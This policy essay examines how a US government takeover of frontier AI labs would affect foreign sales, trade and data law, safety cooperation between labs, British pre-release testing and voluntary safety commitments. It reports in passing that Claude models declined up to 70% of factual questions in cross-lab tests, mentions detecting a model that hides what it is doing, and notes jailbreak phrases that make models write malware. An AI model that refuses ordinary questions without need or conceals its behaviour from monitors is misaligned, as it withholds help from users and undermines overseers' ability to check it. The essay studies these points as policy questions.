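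In 2010 a WTO panel decided that any entity under government control was a public body. The case concerned American duties on Chinese goods whose makers had bought steel and other materials from state-owned companies and borrowed from state-owned banks. On appeal in 2011, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the panel's test and ruled that a public body must possess or exercise governmental authority. Majority ownership alone does not prove such authority, though evidence of "meaningful control" can help prove it. The Appellate Body accepted that the banks were public bodies because there was evidence that they carried out government policy. It rejected the same finding about the steel suppliers because American officials had relied mainly on who owned them.

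The United States strongly objected to this ruling and blocked the appointment of new judges partly because of it, and the Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019. Under the test that Washington preferred for Chinese companies, Columbia would be a public body as soon as the government bought it. Under the Appellate Body's test, its status would depend on whether Washington used it to carry out policy, for instance by telling it to favour American exporters. Even a private lab's discount could count as a subsidy if the government had directed the lab to give it.

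These WTO subsidy rules cover only goods. Access to a model over the internet is usually a service, and the WTO has no comparable rules for services, so the Foreign Subsidies Regulation would be a much more immediate concern for Columbia.

Trade law could also limit Europe's ability to exclude Columbia. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, warns that regulations which favour a country's own AI companies may breach trade rules against discrimination, but notes that trade agreements contain exceptions for privacy and national security. A European government that wanted to keep a foreign state's model out of its ministries would probably rely on these exceptions.

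### Investment screening and personal data

Buying a German software company would be a foreign investment, unlike selling a model. Under a 2019 EU regulation, national authorities screening such investments may consider whether a foreign government controls the buyer, including through ownership or significant funding. They could therefore consider Columbia's ownership from the start, even if the German company did nothing sensitive.

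The Portuguese health ministry would probably worry more about its patients' data. EU law lets organizations send personal data freely only to places whose protection the Commission considers adequate, and Aaronson counts 15 such countries in 2024. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. The present arrangement covers American organizations that sign up to it and answer to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission. A private lab can join, but a US government office probably could not, and it is uncertain whether a government-owned company could.

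If Columbia could not join, it could offer contractual safeguards. But the ministry would have to judge whether these could protect the data from Columbia's shareholder, the US government, which also runs the National Security Agency. Keeping the data in Lisbon would help only if Columbia could not read it from America.

### Intel's government shareholder

Intel has already warned that the US government's stake in the company could affect its international sales. According to Capital Brief's *Intel warns US govt stake could impact international sales*, the government paid for its stake of about 10% with $5.7 billion in grants it had not yet paid out and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave programme. The stake did not include a board seat.

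Intel warned investors that the government's stake could subject it to "foreign subsidy laws" or other restrictions abroad. It also warned of "adverse reactions" from customers and foreign governments, as quoted in The Nightly's *Intel says Trump deal has risks for shareholders, international sales*. Intel made 76% of its sales outside the United States. China alone accounted for 29%, according to Fox Business' *Intel warns Trump's equity stake could hurt business operations*.

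Intel's warning is only weak evidence that a state shareholding harms foreign sales. Listed companies describe almost every serious risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over one they left out. The grants would have counted as government contributions under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation even if Intel had given no shares in return, and giving shares arguably made the money look less like a subsidy. Chinese distrust of Intel also predates the stake. In October 2024 a Chinese industry association accused the company of security failings and called for a review of its products.

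If the US government took a 5% stake in OpenAI, as the two have reportedly discussed, the legal effect on OpenAI's European sales would probably be similarly small. Customers might still worry that officials would use the stake to influence the company informally, though the June order to Anthropic showed that officials can influence a developer without owning shares in it.

### Huawei and DeepSeek

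Foreign governments have restricted the telecoms equipment maker Huawei and the AI developer DeepSeek, although neither is officially state-owned. Huawei says its employees own it, and DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. Many of the restrictions stem from a fear that Beijing could give these companies orders, partly because a 2017 Chinese law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work.

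| Restriction | Stated ground | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Australia on 5G suppliers, 2018 | Some suppliers were "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" | 5G mobile networks |
| Britain on Huawei, July 2020 | American sanctions had made it too hard to be sure that its future equipment was secure | No new 5G equipment after 2020, and removal of the rest by the end of 2027 |
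| Italy on DeepSeek, January 2025 | Inadequate answers about how it handled personal data | Processing of Italian users' data |
| Australia on DeepSeek, February 2025 | An "unacceptable level of security risk" | Government devices |
| South Korea on DeepSeek, February 2025 | Failure to comply with privacy law | New downloads of the app, until April 2025 |

Australia's 5G rule is the closest precedent for excluding Columbia, because it depends on whether a foreign government can give a supplier orders. By that standard, Anthropic was already a risky supplier in June 2026, when it obeyed the Commerce Department's order within hours. A takeover would make that risk more obvious.

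None of these measures closed a country's whole market to the company. An Australian can still buy a Huawei watch or use DeepSeek on her own phone. The restrictions on DeepSeek in the table mainly covered its app and online service, which send data to China. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's open-weight model from their own servers within days of its becoming famous in January 2025. Columbia could reassure some customers by letting a European company run its model, if the US government were willing to share the weights.

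### Whether nationalization would close markets

Some foreign customers would leave if the US government owned their supplier. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, reports that Canada and other countries became more sceptical about buying American F-35 fighter jets that would need maintenance in the United States. Lockheed Martin, which makes the jets, is a private company, so these buyers were worried about the American government's influence. Foreign customers of a nationalized AI lab would worry about that influence even more.

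The usual reply is that buyers accept a state-linked supplier when the alternatives are worse. Denmark decided to buy 16 more F-35s in October 2025, although Trump had refused earlier that year to rule out using force to take Greenland from it. Frazier notes that many countries have accepted dependence on American chips or Chinese open-weight models. In January 2020, Britain had few other suppliers to choose from and allowed Huawei up to 35% of some parts of its 5G network, while keeping it out of the most sensitive parts. Britain reversed the decision six months later, after new American sanctions.

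A simple calculation shows why different customers might decide differently. Suppose Columbia's model is worth €10 million a year more to a buyer than the best alternative. Each year there is a probability *q* that Washington will cut off the service or read the buyer's data, which would cost the buyer *L*. Buying from Columbia makes sense as long as *qL* is less than €10 million. These numbers are invented:

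| Buyer | Cost of abuse (*L*) | Highest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch insurer | €50 million | 20% |
| Portuguese health ministry | €500 million | 2% |

If a takeover raised both buyers' estimates of *q* from 1% to 5%, the ministry would leave and the insurer would stay. If a competitor then improved until Columbia's advantage was worth only €2 million, the insurer's limit would fall to 4%, and the insurer would leave too.

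A nationalized American lab would probably lose many contracts with ministries, armed forces and telecoms companies abroad, but far fewer with ordinary businesses, at least while its models were clearly the best. Some ministries would still choose the American model over a European or Chinese one because they need its newest abilities or distrust Beijing more than Washington.

How long the other customers stayed would depend on how the US government behaved. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports, mostly through Gazprom, and European buyers had known for decades that the Russian government controlled the company. They began to leave in large numbers only after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut deliveries to several of them. By 2024 Russia's share had fallen to about 19%.

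## Safety cooperation between laboratories and voluntary commitments

Like customers, competing labs and foreign governments depend on what an American lab is allowed to share. Labs warn each other about misuse, foreign government institutes test models before release, and the companies have made public promises about safety. Nationalization would probably make it easier for American labs to share information with each other. It would also let the US government decide whether foreign institutes could test the models, and it could leave nobody responsible for keeping some of the promises.

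### Exchange between American labs

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats and worrying new capabilities. For example, if criminals found a phrase that made one company's model write malware, that company could warn the others before the criminals tried it elsewhere.

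In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each gave the other access through its ordinary API, with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while o3, a model that reasons before answering, behaved about as well as Claude or better. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time and so made few false claims. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes.

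The two companies were still competitors. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had broken terms that forbid customers from using the model to build a competing one. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. If the US government owned both labs, it would have little commercial reason to keep Claude's methods from OpenAI's engineers. It could let one team study the other's weights and training records, which would go well beyond what either company offered in 2025.

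Antitrust law also limits what competitors can agree on. A warning about a flaw carries little legal risk, but a court might treat an agreement to delay new models as a conspiracy to restrict competition, even if the labs made it for safety reasons. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He did not name the law in that passage, but antitrust is the most likely obstacle.

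The antitrust obstacle to safety cooperation would mostly disappear if the government bought the labs and ran them together. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that a parent company cannot illegally conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns, and in 2004 that the antitrust laws do not apply to the Postal Service, because it is part of the government. A 5% government stake in each lab would not remove the obstacle.

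The US government can relax antitrust law for the labs without owning them. The Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust suits over those agreements. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A similar agreement might allow the labs to set a common waiting period before they release a new model.

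A takeover could also create barriers inside a lab. The June order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Google DeepMind is based in London, and many of its researchers are not American. If the US government controlled DeepMind, it might require clearance before a researcher in California could show a colleague in London the results of a safety test.

### The dispute over Britain's institute

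Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers to let it test their models. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI worked voluntarily with the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, in 2025 to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. The AI Security Institute records that it and the American institute had already agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them.

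The institute wrote to a parliamentary committee about its lack of access to Mythos 5.1. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute said in the letter, published in September 2026, that Anthropic had made clear when releasing the model that no organization outside the United States had access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, added that his staff still tested some of the most capable models early, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

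Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays Politico's account that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before its partners received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The British government's statement neither confirmed nor denied the request and said the institute was still working closely with the US government and the companies.

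As reported, the request would have delayed British testing without banning it. It also fitted existing policy. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that, under the June executive order, the government's voluntary preview of a model was to come before any other "trusted partner" saw it.

It is uncertain whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Mint reports that the company appears to have followed it, but neither government has published the request or said when the White House made it. Anthropic reportedly gave the institute no explanation. The unnamed American official said the policy had applied to every new frontier model, yet the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both could be true if American agencies had finished with Astra before the institute tested it.

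On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request that AI developers not share models, but spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. In a speech about the outcome the next day, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that Britain had been working with the US government and the labs "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, The Tribune reported. He also mentioned talks at the United Nations and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland.

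The best public evidence for the reversal is therefore a British minister's speech, and the American side does not seem to have published any terms. Narayan said the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which doesn't show whether Anthropic had shared Mythos 5.1. Outsiders may never find out, because he told Parliament in January that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests (quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

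When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He added that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models.

All this happened while the labs were private. After a takeover, the White House would not need to ask them to withhold a model, because it could decide who could test it. British testers' work would also become more delicate. A bad result now embarrasses a company, which can fix the flaw. If the US government were the developer, the same result would embarrass an ally, and American officials could classify the finding or stop inviting the British institute. But outside testing would also be more valuable, because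 CAISI would be judging its own government's models.

### Who would still be bound

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

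The Chinese developer Zhipu AI was one of the 16 original signatories, and two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed later. Zhipu did not publish a framework by the deadline, and neither did some Western signatories. Zhipu signed for itself, not for the Chinese government, although Chinese state funds have invested in it. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on a list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. An American lab can still publish safety research that Zhipu can read, but it might already need permission to send Zhipu an unpublished safety tool.

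A pledge stays with the company that made it, even if its staff and models go elsewhere. Inflection AI signed the Seoul commitments two months after Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff. Microsoft signed too, so the employees it had hired were still covered. But if the US government moved Anthropic's researchers and weights into a new federal laboratory, Anthropic might remain a signatory with no models for its commitments to cover.

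The legal form of a promise affects whether it would survive a government takeover. A contract with an outside auditor normally survives a change of shareholders. The Seoul pledge is not legally binding. The Federal Trade Commission could still bring a case against an American company that breaks a public promise, for deceiving its customers, but it could hardly bring one against a federal agency.

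The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Other companies have to show compliance in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The 2024 agreement between the British and American AI safety institutes is a political commitment between governments, so it would not depend on who owned the labs. However, it did not prevent the White House's request in September.

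| Promise | The state buys the company | A government office absorbs the labs | Officials classify the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with an auditor | Continues, unless it lets one side leave after a change of control | Stays with the old company unless the office takes it on | The auditor needs security clearance or has to stop |
| Seoul pledge | The company is still a signatory, but its new owner can abandon the pledge | The office has promised nothing until it makes the pledge itself | The lab may be unable to publish what it promised |
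| EU code of practice | Continues unless the company withdraws; the AI Act applies either way | To sell in the EU, the office must sign or show compliance another way | Officials may withhold records that the code requires |
| Agreement between governments | Continues, and the government can now supply the models itself | The same | Officials may share secrets with an ally, but can also refuse |

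The government could adopt all of the companies' pledges on the day of the takeover. Other governments might even give its promise more weight than a company's, since it would cover every American lab. But the next president could drop the promise, as Trump dropped Biden's reporting requirement. Congress would have to pass a law to bind later administrations to it.

### American and Russian weapons scientists

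State-owned laboratories can still cooperate with foreign counterparts on technical work, even if they design nuclear weapons. In February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of its two weapons design laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore, and the American directors visited Russia the same month. US Energy Secretary James Watkins had approved the exchange, and the new Russian atomic energy ministry supported it. Some of the scientists already knew each other from a 1988 experiment in which the two countries measured each other's nuclear tests.

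Researchers from Los Alamos and Sarov, the closed city where Soviet scientists had designed their first bomb, began their cooperation with basic physics. In 1993 they ran joint experiments in both countries, using explosives to create extremely strong magnetic fields.

From 1994 the laboratories worked on the more urgent problem of securing Russia's plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Russia had over a thousand tonnes of these materials, and many sites had poor records and weak protection against theft by their own staff. The US Energy Department let its laboratories make contracts directly with Russian ones, and together they installed radiation detectors at gates, cameras and computerized inventories. The two governments had made little progress on a separate programme, partly because they disagreed about how much of Russia's sites Americans could see. The laboratories had demonstration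 systems working within about a year.

The scientists proposed much of this work, but they needed their governments' permission. Washington paid for it, and Moscow decided who could enter the closed cities. Both governments kept weapon designs out of the discussions.

Cooperation between American and Russian weapons laboratories became harder in the late 1990s. Accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos led the United States to tighten its rules on foreign visitors in 1999, and Russia's security service made it harder for Americans to visit sensitive sites. Russia also came to need less help. In October 1996 the director of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk killed himself, apparently in despair because he could not pay his staff, but a decade later Russia's economy had recovered enough for the government to afford to run its own laboratories.

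The governments then stopped most of the remaining cooperation. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended much of its nuclear cooperation with Russia, and late that year Russia said it would end most joint work on securing nuclear material. In 2016 Russia suspended a 2013 agreement on nuclear research meant to let the laboratories work together again.

Secret state laboratories in the United States and Russia, former enemies, shared useful safety work for about two decades. State-run AI labs in the United States and China might likewise share methods for keeping terrorists from stealing model weights or for detecting when a model is hiding what it is doing. But American and Russian scientists who wanted to continue had to stop once their governments withdrew permission. Private labs have a little more freedom because they can publish a safety method without asking permission,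 unless export law forbids it.

AI labs may cooperate less than the weapons laboratories of the 1990s did. Russia accepted American help largely because it was short of money, which China is not. A technique that makes an AI model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a better lock on a plutonium store does not make a bomb more powerful. Officials would therefore have more reason to keep AI safety research secret.

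### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026 assumes that private companies will continue to build AI models. It states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor then assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that any problems are fixed.

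Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or require a single testing method. The accord says that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law.

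If the government bought a lab's shares and kept its board, the company could still follow the accord, though the government would choose the directors. If a government office absorbed the lab, no board would remain to receive the auditor's report. The president would also supervise his own project, so someone outside his control would have to take the committee's place.

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose experts can inspect the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites and make public recommendations. The board cannot order the department to do anything. In 2018 the department issued an order that restricted the board's access to information and sites, and Congress passed a law the next year to protect that access. A similar board for AI would need a legal right to see classified training records. It would probably also need the power to halt training,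 although the nuclear board has never had the power to halt weapons work.

### The statements of 30 November

Two months after the accord, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for stricter limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation to require risk assessments, testing, audits and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a lab with much the same access as employees. The legislation would also limit how far AI can speed up its own development, and would control the overall pace of frontier AI. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

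He proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also wants the government to have the power to block training or release, and says that only a law can ensure "universal compliance", according to Ya Libnan, which republished an Axios article. The same article reports that David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than small companies can.

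If the government became the developer, the president could order the waiting period immediately, without a new law. He could also cancel it a week later if he heard that a Chinese lab was catching up. A law would be harder to set aside, but the agency that enforced it would be regulating its own government. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to a separate commission. Sacks's objection would become stronger after a takeover, since a small AI company would have to ask permission from a government that was also its competitor.

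A takeover would also weaken the method Amodei has relied on so far, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. This works only if researchers can choose between employers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the method does more good than harm even now. He thinks that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, and that by competing it pushes other labs to build superintelligence faster.

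OpenAI's proposal relies more on agreement between labs. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman argue for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay gives governments no specific role and leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

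OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens and gives each one a probability before seeing it. If the passage has *N* tokens and the model gives the whole passage a probability *P*, then:

perplexity = *P*^(−1/*N*)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

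Perplexity is hard to compare between labs because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a passage a probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million. If the first lab divides the passage into 10 tokens, its model's perplexity is 2^2, or 4. If the second lab divides it into 20, its model's perplexity is 2. The second model looks much better, although both predicted the passage equally well. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that comparisons between labs are difficult and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The paper adds that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its own internal code.

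A government that ran all the American labs could solve the problem of comparison by requiring every team to use the same text and the same units, such as characters. OpenAI says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other American labs follow similar standards, and common ownership would end that difficulty. OpenAI also says it paused work on its most capable models in September and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but a single owner could pause all the labs together.

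OpenAI decided to publish its perplexity figures over time, although competitors could learn from them. A government that saw China as the competitor might classify the figures, and foreign governments would then know less about how close American models were to a threshold. OpenAI's essay describes how far AI should exceed human intelligence as a question that "society must answer". If the government took over the company and kept the figures secret, a small group of officials could answer that question without telling anyone else.
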